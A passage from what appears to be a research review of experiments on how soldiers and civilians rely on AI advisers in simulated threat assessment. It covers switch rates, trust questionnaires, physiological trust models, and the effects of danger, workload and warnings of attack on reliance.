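The switch rate shows only that she followed the classifier more under threat. Her accuracy improved, with net corrections rising from 6 to 9, but she almost stopped resisting bad advice. She did not distinguish good advice from bad in either condition. Whether the classifier was right or wrong, she switched in 60 percent of cases without threat and 90 percent under threat. If she could tell the difference, her RAIR and RSR would add up to more than 100 percent.

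Her greater willingness to switch helped only because the classifier was usually right when they disagreed. If enemy deception reversed the mix, so that she was right in 20 disagreements and the classifier in 10, the same percentages would give a net loss of 6 without threat and 9 under threat. Even with the original mix, she would do more harm under threat if each error she introduced did more than twice the damage that each correction prevented. This could easily happen if the errors led to strikes on civilians and the corrections prevented missed trucks.

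Two people can also have the same switch rate and very different results. For example, two analysts each switch 18 times, which gives both a switch rate of 60 percent. The first always switches to a right answer and makes 18 net corrections. The second switches to 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and ends up with two more errors than she started with.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in an experiment on cyberattacks against drones. After the event, 57 people with some experience of AI audited 20 alerts from a real classifier, selected so that the classifier was right on 14 and wrong on 6. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

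| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switch rate | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Switch rates were the same for the dashboard and the chatbot, but people using the chatbot were much less likely to keep a correct judgement when the classifier was wrong. Average trust ratings were also almost identical, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, so neither switch rates nor a trust questionnaire would have revealed this difference.

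People with either interface also seem to have followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. On average, chatbot users gave up a correct judgement in 89 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong, but corrected a wrong judgement in only 48 percent of the cases where the advice was right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included alerts on which the classifier was confident and wrong. The averages also rest on very few decisions per person, since each participant saw only six wrong verdicts, and these counted only if the participant had first judged the case correctly. Participants were not under threat or time pressure.

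These measures generally suffer from having too few informative cases. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, a person is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, 100 cases will produce about 18 in which only the classifier is right and 8 in which only the person is. In a session of 20 cases, only one or two would test whether a participant resists bad advice. Researchers can include more wrong advice, but participants may then notice that the system is unreliable and treat it differently. A more accurate classifier makes the problem worse because its errors are rarer and therefore harder to study.

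An overall RAIR or RSR also combines reliance on flags with reliance on their absence, and threat can shift the two in opposite directions. To separate them, researchers have to calculate both measures once for flagged contacts and once for unflagged ones, which leaves even fewer cases for each calculation.

### Bodily signals

Stopping an operator every minute to ask about trust is impractical in a command post, so some researchers try to infer trust from physiological signals. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) at the University of Colorado did this with a simulated intelligence task, described in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. A simulated autonomous system classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not, and two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could ignore a classification or review it by looking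 at a visual image, a thermal image and technical data from the satellite, then agreeing or disagreeing. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph next, so the two tasks competed for their time.

Twelve people completed four sessions each with the system. Their mean age was about 26, and most were studying for or held degrees in science or engineering. The system was right 67 percent of the time in some sessions and 84 percent in others, and it explained itself in either terse or natural language. Participants did not know the percentages. Every 45 seconds the task paused and they moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which gave 2,304 ratings in total. The ratings corresponded fairly closely to answers on the Jian trust questionnaire, which accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the ratings.

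Meanwhile, sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and both electrical activity (EEG) and blood oxygen in the brain. Rindfuss and colleagues combined these measurements with participants' behaviour and background to predict the ratings. They set aside one of the six trials in each session, fitted a model to the others and used it to predict the ratings in the trial they had set aside. The model accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in ratings, with a typical error of 13 percent of the rating scale.

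Besides bodily signals, the model could use how often people reviewed or agreed with the system, their age, and their scores on personality and trust questionnaires, so its results are weaker evidence that bodily signals reveal trust than they first appear. When Rindfuss and colleagues fitted the model to all the data, it kept 69 percent of the candidate behavioural measures and 28 percent of the EEG measures. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so a model that could identify each person from their background would predict much of the variation without detecting any change in trust. Predictions for a person got worse when the researchers left all of that person's data out of the fitting, so a headquarters that fitted such a model to one group of analysts could not expect it to work as well on another.

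In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) used the same satellite task with ten people from the University of California, Davis, but relied on EEG alone. They recorded 62 channels and calculated signal strength in six frequency bands before each trust rating, which participants gave every 30 seconds. Their model treats trust as a hidden state that carries over from one moment to the next, and it allows the link between brain activity and trust to be non-linear.

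For each participant, Qin and colleagues fitted the model to some trials and tested it on others. The average correlation between predicted and reported trust was 0.60, compared with 0.49 for a linear version that also followed trust over time and 0.36 for one that treated each rating separately. The typical error was 12.3 percent of the scale, not significantly better than the linear version's 12.8 percent. The model therefore tracked changes in trust better than the linear version, but its predictions were not clearly closer to the actual ratings. Because the researchers fitted and tested the model within each person, the results don't show whether it would work for anyone new. They also let the model use brain activity from later in a trial to estimate earlier ratings, which a live system could not do.

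Both models predict self-reported trust. Even a perfect model would give a commander only the rating an analyst would have entered on the slider. If those ratings do not predict whether the analyst follows the next classification, estimates of them from sensor data won't either.

Neither study varied danger, and the participants stood to lose only part of their payment. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their analysis of trust because those suited to aviation track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A faster heartbeat after a wrong classification may indicate falling trust in an office, but during a missile alert it may only be a response to the alert. To distinguish loss of trust from fear, researchers would need to vary danger and the system's reliability independently. Until someone has done this, interfaces that adapt to measured trust risk responding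 to fear instead.

### When trust ratings fail to predict use

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has run two studies with serving personnel that show how hard it is to connect reliability, trust and use. In the earlier study, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tried to make operators trust a more accurate aid more than a less accurate one. The 22 participants were qualified drone operators, all sergeants or staff sergeants. Each flew an hour-long mission in the Army's simulator, searching for an important person in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, a simulated aid reported enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent accurate for the others.

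Neither the Jian questionnaire nor a second trust questionnaire showed any difference between the groups, but answers to two individual questions differed. Operators with the better aid agreed more that it analysed problems consistently, and more with the statement "When I am uncertain about a decision, I believe the system rather than myself." This is weak evidence, because the researchers singled out two questions from many, but it suggests that operators noticed the aid's quality without changing their overall opinion of it. The aid was also secondary to the main search, so its mistakes may not have mattered much to them.

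The sample was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on trust. They had planned for 34 participants, expecting a large effect, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. They also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions but did not report the result, so it is unclear whether accuracy changed behaviour even though they found no effect on trust.

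Most operators took part in the evening after more than 12 hours on duty, and the gap between ratings of the good and the mediocre aid was largest among those who felt most tired. This conflicts with the theory that strain makes trust follow the evidence less closely. However, dividing 22 people by the aid's accuracy and by three levels of fatigue leaves an average of fewer than four per group. Wilson and colleagues also measured fatigue without varying it, so the tired operators may have differed in other ways.

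The later study, by Ranes and colleagues, recorded both trust and use. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flying hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a computer. In each trial they tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and handled communications, all at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt to do so appeared on the screen when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

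The aviators filled in the propensity questionnaire before the trials and the Jian questionnaire after each one. Those with a greater general tendency to trust automation also reported more trust in this system. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they followed the prompts. Reliability made no detectable difference to use either. Use varied more with the task. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and monitoring in 24.

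The aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. This fits the earlier prediction that busy operators rely on automation whatever they think of it. The finding does not prove that workload caused the reliance, because the prompts appeared when performance was already slipping, and aviators in difficulty may have had other reasons to accept help.

With 17 aviators, the study could reliably detect a link between general trust and use only if the correlation was above 0.6. The questionnaire also produced a single rating for automation that did four jobs, so aviators couldn't report that they trusted it to manage resources but not to handle communications. In the drone rescue experiment, where people rated the suggestions while using them, trust and behaviour were related. Trust may therefore have influenced the aviators' use of the automation even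 though a general rating collected afterwards didn't reveal it.

A questionnaire alone cannot show how operational threat affects soldiers' reliance on a system. Soldiers who rate a system the same in dangerous and safe scenarios may still follow it far more often under fire because they have no time to check it. For the same reason, they may still follow a system that they rate lower in the dangerous scenario. The calibrated-trust research programme's soldier survey, for example, can show which systems soldiers say they would trust, but not what they would do when one of those systems was wrong.

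Recording behaviour alone would not show why operators rely on a system. Two operators may both accept every "hostile" label during a raid, one because he believes the labels and the other because he has only forty seconds for each contact. Their RAIR and RSR would be identical. After the raid, the second will probably start checking labels again, while the first may keep accepting them without checking. A researcher could have told the two apart in advance only by asking them.

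## Simulated threat assessment with a machine adviser

Researchers need to know how much people rely on a machine when the danger stays the same before they can say that danger changes reliance. Several groups have asked people to judge simulated threats with help from a robot, labels on a video or a search tool. None of the participants was in danger, and only one of the experiments varied how dangerous the scenes looked. The results differ widely. In one task, people gave up most of their judgements when a machine contradicted them, while in another the machine's labels had no detectable effect.

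### Advice about something no longer in view

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to act as the operator of an armed drone visiting 12 places. At each place, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, for enemy fighters, and four a tilde (~), for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

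After answering, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a robot gave its opinion. They then answered again and gave a new confidence rating. The robot agreed or objected once more, and participants chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot's advice gave no information about the right answer, because it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether the participant was right or wrong. Participants did not know this and received no feedback on their answers during the task. However, the robot told them at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

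The fictional stakes were high and the same for every participant. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so always withdrawing was not a safe choice. Participants had no deadline for their answers.

Holbrook and colleagues ran the task twice. In the laboratory, 135 undergraduates worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, which was either in the room or projected on a screen. Online, 423 American adults worked with one of three animated robots: the same humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, or a machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box.

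| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

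When the robot disagreed, accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points among the undergraduates and 24 among the online participants. People almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so the drop across all 12 places would have been about half as large.

It is less clear how well people chose which answers to give up. If the undergraduates had switched regardless of whether they were right, about 46 percent of their final answers would have been correct. The actual figure was 53.8 percent, which suggests they had some ability to tell which answers were wrong. The same calculation for the online adults gives about 45 percent, which is more than they achieved. Yet Holbrook and colleagues found that people in both groups were more likely to reverse a wrong first answer than a right one. The online figures fit that finding only if first answers were unusually accurate in the trials where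 the robot disagreed, so those figures are a poor basis for calculating RAIR or RSR.

The robot's body made little difference to how often people changed their minds. Its presence in the room had no effect, and online, people changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1 percent with the text box. This is relevant to military software, which mostly presents its output as text and coloured frames.

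The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. Participants who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. On average, the online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just to conform. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot highly because they had just spent several minutes following its advice.

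Undergraduates who switched their answer when the robot disagreed had also been less confident at the start, averaging 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Switching did not make them more confident. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, even though its agreement contained no information. An operator who treats a machine's agreement as a second opinion could become more confident in a mistake in the same way.

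Holbrook and colleagues call all this overtrust. They suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, but this would have been difficult. If their errors are unrelated, someone who is right 55 percent of the time will disagree with a robot that is right 90 percent of the time in about 46 percent of cases. That is five or six disagreements in 12 trials, and the random robot produced six. A participant who felt she was doing little better than guessing could not have used the number of disagreements to tell whether the robot was accurate or random.

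Participants had no evidence that the robot was excellent, but they could reasonably expect a machine to remember which symbol was on a photograph, and the photograph no longer showed them the answer. The experiment shows that people readily defer when they are unsure, cannot check and have no record of the machine's errors. They might defer less about whether a man is hostile, which a machine is not obviously better placed to know.

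People were also less willing to reverse an "ally" answer than an "enemy" one, so the robot had more influence when it advised against killing than when it advised killing. This fits the prediction that fear of a grave error lowers trust only in advice that could lead to that error. However, reluctance to kill would produce the same pattern even if people's opinion of the robot did not change.

### Labels on something still in view

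Officer cadets in Australia behaved very differently. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In the scenario, the colleagues were in danger but the gunner was not.

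Each cadet watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds. They moved a crosshair with a mouse and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin and approached a colleague, carrying a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Every scene came with correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The researchers added the labels to the film to imitate Athena AI, a product that draws boxes round objects and names them, so the study used no real classifier.

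Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. In the cabin clips, what the person was carrying did affect this. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves, and that soldiers might underuse such systems.

But cadets who ignored these labels were not underrelying on them, because the experiment used correct and incorrect labels equally often, so the labels provided no useful information. A cadet who noticed a camera labeled "rifle" had good reason to disregard the next label. To find out whether cadets neglect useful labels, researchers would have to show them labels that are usually right.

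Good advice could have helped the cadets. Dobos and colleagues' estimates suggest that the right decision in their scenes was not obvious, although they describe it as obvious. If those estimates come from a logit model, the usual choice for this kind of experiment, cadets made the right decision in the sharper cabin clips about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the person had a camera, shooting at the person in the remaining cases.

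The analysis could also have missed an influence on how often cadets fired, because it measured only whether their decisions were right. If any label, right or wrong, made cadets more likely to shoot, they would have made more right decisions about rifles and more wrong ones about cameras, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain the gap.

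| | Holbrook and colleagues | Dobos and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Undergraduates and online adults | Officer cadets |
| What they judged | A symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | A person in a 20-second film |
| When advice came | After a first answer | During the film, before any answer |
| Warning | The robot said it could be wrong | The briefing said labels could be wrong |
| Measure | Share of first answers reversed | Effect of labels on the chance of a right decision |

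Both sets of data partly test whether unclear evidence leads people to rely on the machine. In the drone task, people who were less confident in their first answer switched answers more often, which is consistent with this explanation. The Australian researchers showed some clips at lower resolution. On the same reading of their estimates, correct decisions in the cabin series fell from about 60 percent to just under half, and labels still had no significant effect. A poor picture alone therefore does not seem to make people follow labels.

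A more promising explanation is that the cadets could keep looking at the film while they decided. Even when the film was blurred, the person was still on the screen, so the cadet could check the label against the image. In the drone task the symbol had disappeared, and participants had only their memory and the robot to rely on. Being able to check would also have let cadets notice when a label was wrong, which drone operators could never do with the robot. Neither experiment separates the effect of still having the image from the effect of noticing the adviser's errors. A researcher could separate them by removing the film before the cadet decides, or by telling drone operators after each trial whether the robot was right.

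Dobos and colleagues think their warning that labels could be wrong may have made the cadets sceptical. All the cadets heard it, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with. The robot in the drone task gave a similar warning and people still followed its advice, which suggests that a general warning has little effect by itself. Cadets may take a warning from a briefing officer more seriously, though.

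Neither group of researchers varied the timing of the advice, so its effect is also untested. The drone operators had committed to an answer first, yet they still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. But the robot drew their attention to the disagreement and asked them to choose again, whereas a cadet could overlook a label.

Neither experiment can show whether military training explains the difference, because one included only civilians and the other only cadets. Testing this would require giving both groups the same task, as Kahn and colleagues did.

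The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, about a third of them with each kind of label, but the researchers split these between two series and two resolutions. A 20-point drop caused by wrong labels would probably have been visible in at least some of the results, but a five-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The study is therefore good evidence that labels did not sway cadets as strongly as the robot swayed the drone operators, but weak evidence that they had no influence at all.

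### Trust that follows the scene

If trust depends on being able to look for oneself, people should trust a machine more when its verdict matches what they see. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Trust in the Danger Zone* with 118 psychology students. Each student played a soldier travelling ahead of a convoy through a simulated town with an unseen robot partner. At each of 24 stops, the student examined the scene for about 20 seconds, then received a text message with the robot's verdict, "safe" or "threat", and a reason for it.

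The researchers varied how dangerous the scenes looked. The safest had new buildings and mostly calm people, while the most dangerous had broken windows, fire or smoke, abandoned packages and people who seemed ready to riot. The student sat at a computer throughout, so this changed the evidence that an attack was likely but not the danger to the student. The robot's assessments usually matched appearances. It classified seven of the eight safest-looking scenes as safe and seven of the eight most dangerous-looking ones as threats.

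Students rated their confidence in each verdict and their willingness to act on the robot's recommendation, both on a five-point scale. The average of the two was about 4 when the verdict matched the scene and about 2.5 when it did not. As scenes looked more dangerous, trust in "threat" verdicts rose and trust in "safe" verdicts fell.

A well-calibrated operator should respond that way to a higher base rate. The appearance of danger had only a small effect on trust when averaged over both verdicts, but the interaction between appearance and verdict was very large.

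Lin and colleagues regard the students as broadly rational for this reason, but their data can't rule out the less flattering explanation that people trust a machine when it repeats what they already think. In one scene, which showed people near a bus stop outside some offices, the robot reported a threat. It told half the students that an X-ray camera had detected a weapon. A robot is most useful when it detects something its partner can't see, yet trust in this report was fairly low. Nobody told the students how accurate the robot was, so we can't tell how much trust the report deserved. This was also the only scene in which the robot reported a threat where little danger was visible, so the result may reflect peculiarities of that scene.

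The experiment was designed mainly to compare two kinds of transparency. Half the students had a robot that explained itself with physical evidence, such as chemical traces or a metal object. The other half had one that claimed to read people's emotions and intentions from their breathing, speech or posture. Lin and colleagues expected students to see the robot as an advanced tool if it gave physical reasons, and as more like a human teammate if it gave psychological ones. In an earlier study with written scenarios, the same group had found that people trusted physical analysis more.

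In the simulated town, the kind of explanation the robot gave made no overall difference to trust, but it did change which students trusted the robot most. Before the task, students had rated their confidence in security robots that judge people psychologically. Among those who then worked with such a robot, this confidence correlated with trust during the task at 0.42. Among those whose robot gave physical reasons, the correlation was −0.10. A headquarters that introduces software presented as able to detect hostile intent may therefore find that its analysts disagree from the start about how much to trust it, even if their average trust looks reasonable.

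Dangerous-looking scenes also made the students more anxious, raising their average anxiety rating from 1.6 to 2.6 out of 5. But students who reported more anxiety did not trust the robot noticeably more or less than the others. This comparison between people does not show whether making the same person more anxious would change that person's trust. The students also rated the robot's advice without ever having to act on it.

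### What happens when the operator does nothing

How a machine presents its judgement can change people's behaviour even if the judgement stays the same. In an experiment reported by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along desert routes. They had to make sure each soldier was marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose an enemy-free route for a convoy. The researchers analysed results from 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had no experience with drones.

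Everyone flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy, in varying order:

- With manual control, the drones photographed possible targets and the person classified them.
- With advice, a message also suggested a classification, but the person still had to select one.
- With consent, the software had already selected its classification, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- With veto, the software classified and filed the target by itself, and the person could go back and correct it.

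The level of threat stayed the same, with ten enemies in each mission. The drones missed two targets each time and, when they classified targets, got two wrong. Participants knew that the drones would be right about 90 percent of the time.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
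| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong convoy routes chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Advice and consent gave people the same information, but under consent they no longer had to enter the classification themselves. This one difference improved accuracy by four points, or about one target per mission, and reduced workload and distress. Advice brought no significant improvement over manual control. Several participants explained that they still had to study each picture and make the selection, so the suggestion saved them little work.

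People were about as accurate overall under veto as under consent, but they left more of the software's wrong classifications uncorrected than at any other level. They also found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed. If the accuracy score covers all 26 targets in a mission, a person who did nothing under veto would have scored about 85 percent. The average was 88.5 percent, so supervision corrected only about one of the software's four errors. This is hard to see in the overall score because the software was usually right.

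Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels, so the neglect of errors under veto cannot be inferred from how much people said they trusted the system. Rebensky and colleagues also counted how often participants took photographs themselves, as a sign of distrust. Participants did this most under advice, but the combined test of the two trust measures narrowly missed significance. The count is also ambiguous because people with less work have more time to take photographs. Before the analysis, the researchers removed six participants with extreme trust or distrust scores, which would have made it harder to see how extreme an individual's trust or distrust can be.

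These results suggest another reason why the Australian labels had so little effect. A label on a film leaves the whole decision to the gunner, much like the advice that brought no measurable benefit to Rebensky and colleagues' participants. If the weapon had automatically followed the label unless the gunner objected, the labels would almost certainly have affected the outcome, even if the gunners' opinion of them had been no higher.

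### Help with reading and judging reports

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a tool designed to help intelligence analysts with their reading. The participants were German soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security. The researchers analysed results from 29 of them, aged 20 to 33.

The soldiers had 30 minutes to report on the 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles, some in Arabic, Persian, Russian or French. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. In the first 25 minutes they answered factual questions and named a source for each answer. In the last five they judged how likely various statements about the attack were to be true, and how confident they felt.

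Fourteen soldiers used deepCOM, a tool based on a language model that answered questions in ordinary German with references to the articles, summarised each article, and marked names, places and dates. The other 15 used the same screen with a keyword search and the opening words of paragraphs. Seven experienced military analysts set the standard by doing the task without the AI functions or a time limit. They took almost four hours on average.

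Soldiers with the AI functions averaged 18.2 points for their answers, compared with 11.5 for those without them. The advantage was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the gas had injured. On questions that required weighing arguments, the difference was not statistically significant. The tool may have helped less with those questions, or the study may have had too few soldiers to detect the help.

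The soldiers with AI also judged probabilities more like the experienced analysts did, with an average deviation of 0.85 compared with 1.04 for the soldiers without it. But they were no more confident than the soldiers without AI, and both groups were less confident than the analysts. Nitzl and colleagues think the deadline may have left everyone worried about what they hadn't read. The tool improved the soldiers' work without raising their confidence, unlike the useless robot in the drone task, which made people more confident by agreeing with them.

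The experiment measures the benefit of having the tool more than whether people relied on it appropriately. Two of the questions could have shown whether they did. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was "none". The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and the articles contained none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. The published scores are group averages, so readers can't tell whether a soldier who got these questions wrong had copied the tool's mistake.

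Soldiers could score well only by agreeing with the seven analysts, so the experiment could not detect an answer better than theirs. Nitzl and colleagues also compare the analysts' four hours with the soldiers' 30 minutes and infer that AI could save time. The soldiers without AI had 30 minutes too, so this comparison is not evidence that the tool saves time. The evidence for greater speed is that soldiers with AI got more right in the same time and said they felt faster.

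Those seven were the only participants in these experiments recruited as practising analysts. Of the 827 other participants whose decisions or ratings the researchers analysed, 110 took part as cadets or serving soldiers. Experience might make analysts harder to sway, since people in the drone task who were surer of their first answer were less likely to change it. But the seven analysts worked without the AI functions, so they never had to decide whether to believe the AI's output.

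## Laboratory experiments that vary danger, stakes and strain

Researchers have studied how danger affects reliance by varying one or two aspects of danger at a time. They have told participants that a mission was risky or that an enemy had attacked their software. They have also given participants too much to do, made them anxious and kept them awake all night. Nobody in these experiments was in real danger, but about 150 of the participants were serving personnel or officer cadets, compared with 110 in the experiments where the danger mostly stayed the same.

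### Higher stakes on paper

The easiest way to raise the stakes in an experiment is to change the scenario. Lyons and Stokes did this in 2012 in a military convoy-routing experiment, where an automated tool and a human adviser recommended different routes. According to Pearson and colleagues' summary, the 40 participants relied more on the automated tool when the scenario was riskier. Lyons and Stokes did not measure trust. The quality of the human adviser's recommendations may also have varied between trials, so the risk may not explain the whole shift.

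Pearson and colleagues' own convoy study seems to show the opposite. Students saw a map that marked past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity and recommended one route, and a 30-second video in which an intelligence officer recommended another. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, but they did not trust the map any more or less. However, every student saw the same scenario, so the study only compares students who perceived more risk with students who perceived less. Trust in the officer may have caused the sense of risk rather than resulted from it, since students who believed him may have rated the city as more dangerous because of what he said about it.

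Neither experiment was a good test of whether danger makes people reject advice altogether. Students had to choose a route for the convoy, and those who rejected the map's advice could follow the officer's or pick a third route that nobody had recommended, so danger could mainly shift reliance from one adviser to the other.

Satterfield's *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* reports two experiments on trust in an autonomous teammate. People trusted the teammate less when they had seen the automation fail during training, but the evidence that they trusted it less as risk increased was mixed. If risk had a large effect on trust in one direction, two experiments designed to look for it would probably have found it more consistently.

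Choosing not to use a machine can also be dangerous. Senior Chief Petty Officer Timothy Johns, a US Navy bomb-disposal specialist, walked into a house in Baquba, Iraq, to look for a reported bomb. He found two pipe bombs under a stairwell, and they exploded as he turned to leave. He had not sent in a robot because people had already been walking around the area and because the robot worked only sporadically inside buildings.

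Yagoda (2013), in *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?*, recounts this incident and tests when people would choose to use such a robot. In the main experiment, 329 people recruited online read profiles of six real ground robots. Each profile included a star rating, supposedly from operators, and a label of high or low operational risk. Participants then judged each robot for six tasks, three of which it suited. One small robot, for example, was suited to searching under a car but not to carrying explosives out of a building.

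Yagoda's score combined ratings of each robot's effectiveness, usefulness and ease of use with participants' willingness to use it. The high-risk label lowered this score by about 4 percent when the robot suited the task and 11 percent when it did not. Star ratings had a larger effect. Robots with the best star ratings scored 17 percent higher than those with the worst when the task was suitable, and 32 percent higher when it was not.

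For robots with the best ratings, the risk label made no significant difference. The rule that weighs trust against perceived risk predicts this for people whose trust is very high. But the result gives the rule only limited support, because the combined score mixes willingness to use a robot with opinions of how good it is. The label also did not specify whether the danger came from using the robot or from going in without it, a distinction that was crucial for Johns. The result may also not apply to decision-support software like Delta or Maven, which only advises, while a bomb-disposal robot does a job itself.

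Descriptions of risk do at least change how people expect to feel. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) reports experiments in which people imagined working with a drone system. Those who read a high-risk scenario expected to feel more nervous, resentful and lonely, and less happy and proud, than those who read a medium- or low-risk one. But participants only predicted these emotions, and expecting to be nervous may not affect decisions the way being nervous does.

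### An attacked system and a heavier workload

In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) had 40 people act on a machine's recommendations after telling some of them that an enemy had attacked the machine. The participants were Air Force graduate students, ranked from second lieutenant to major, and university officer cadets. They used a simulator for weapons directors, the crew members on AWACS radar aircraft who identify threats and direct fighters against them.

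The software recommended where to send each aircraft. Participants could accept a recommendation with a click, accept all the current ones from a menu, or direct an aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse. Before the final mission, half of them read that an information attack had temporarily disabled the system, and that it was working again but its recommendations might be unreliable. Half of the participants in each condition had a heavier workload, with about 2.5 times as many aircraft to direct and enemies to deal with.

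After training, before any of this, all four groups had rated their trust in the system at about 5 on a six-point scale. After the mission their answers and behaviour differed:

| Warning of an attack | Workload | Trust (1–6) | Recommendations accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Light | 4.72 | 82% |
| No | Heavy | 4.90 | 84% |
| Yes | Light | 3.54 | 42% |
| Yes | Heavy | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning greatly reduced both trust and use. Theory predicts this effect when operators suspect deception, and a few sentences in a briefing were enough to produce it. Daly suggests that armed forces could exploit it, because convincing an enemy that someone had tampered with its systems might slow its decisions even if nobody had. The software gave only one kind of recommendation, so the experiment does not show whether people distrusted only the outputs that an attacker could falsify.

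The heavier workload did not change trust, but it roughly halved the warning's effect on acceptance, from a drop of about 40 percentage points under the light workload to about 22 under the heavy one. People with many aircraft to direct probably used the system more because they had no time to do everything by hand. The finding that Army aviators followed more prompts when they felt busy had suggested the same thing, but Daly's evidence is better because he assigned the workload.

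The students in the convoy study trusted the map less when they felt their workload was heavier, partly because weighing it against the officer's video was extra work. In Daly's simulator, accepting a recommendation saved work.

Daly's evidence that a heavy workload reduces the effect of a warning is weaker than it looks, because each group had only ten people. In pairwise comparisons, people who had read the warning accepted significantly more recommendations when their workload was heavy. But to show that workload matters more after a warning, he would have to compare its effect in the warned groups directly with its effect in the unwarned groups. A test of that difference, calculated from his published averages, gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The unwarned groups also already accepted more than 80 percent of recommendations, so workload had less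 room to increase their acceptance.

It is hard to tell which group behaved best because the acceptance rate counts good and bad recommendations alike. Daly's experimental plan lists the system as 85 percent reliable in the warned groups and 100 percent reliable in the others, although he describes the manipulation as planting the idea of an attack. If 85 percent of the recommendations were good, people who rejected 58 percent of them turned down many good ones. They may still have been right if they could direct the aircraft better themselves. However, none of the participants was an experienced weapons director, and someone with more practice might have found working by hand easier and more successful.

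Across all 40 participants, trust and use had a correlation of 0.68, whereas the Army aviators' ratings had not predicted their use of automation. Part of the reason may be that Daly's warning lowered both trust and use, which would produce a correlation across the whole sample even if the two were barely related within each group. A change in trust as large as this one, more than a point on a six-point scale, may therefore affect behaviour, while smaller differences between people do not.

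### Deadlines

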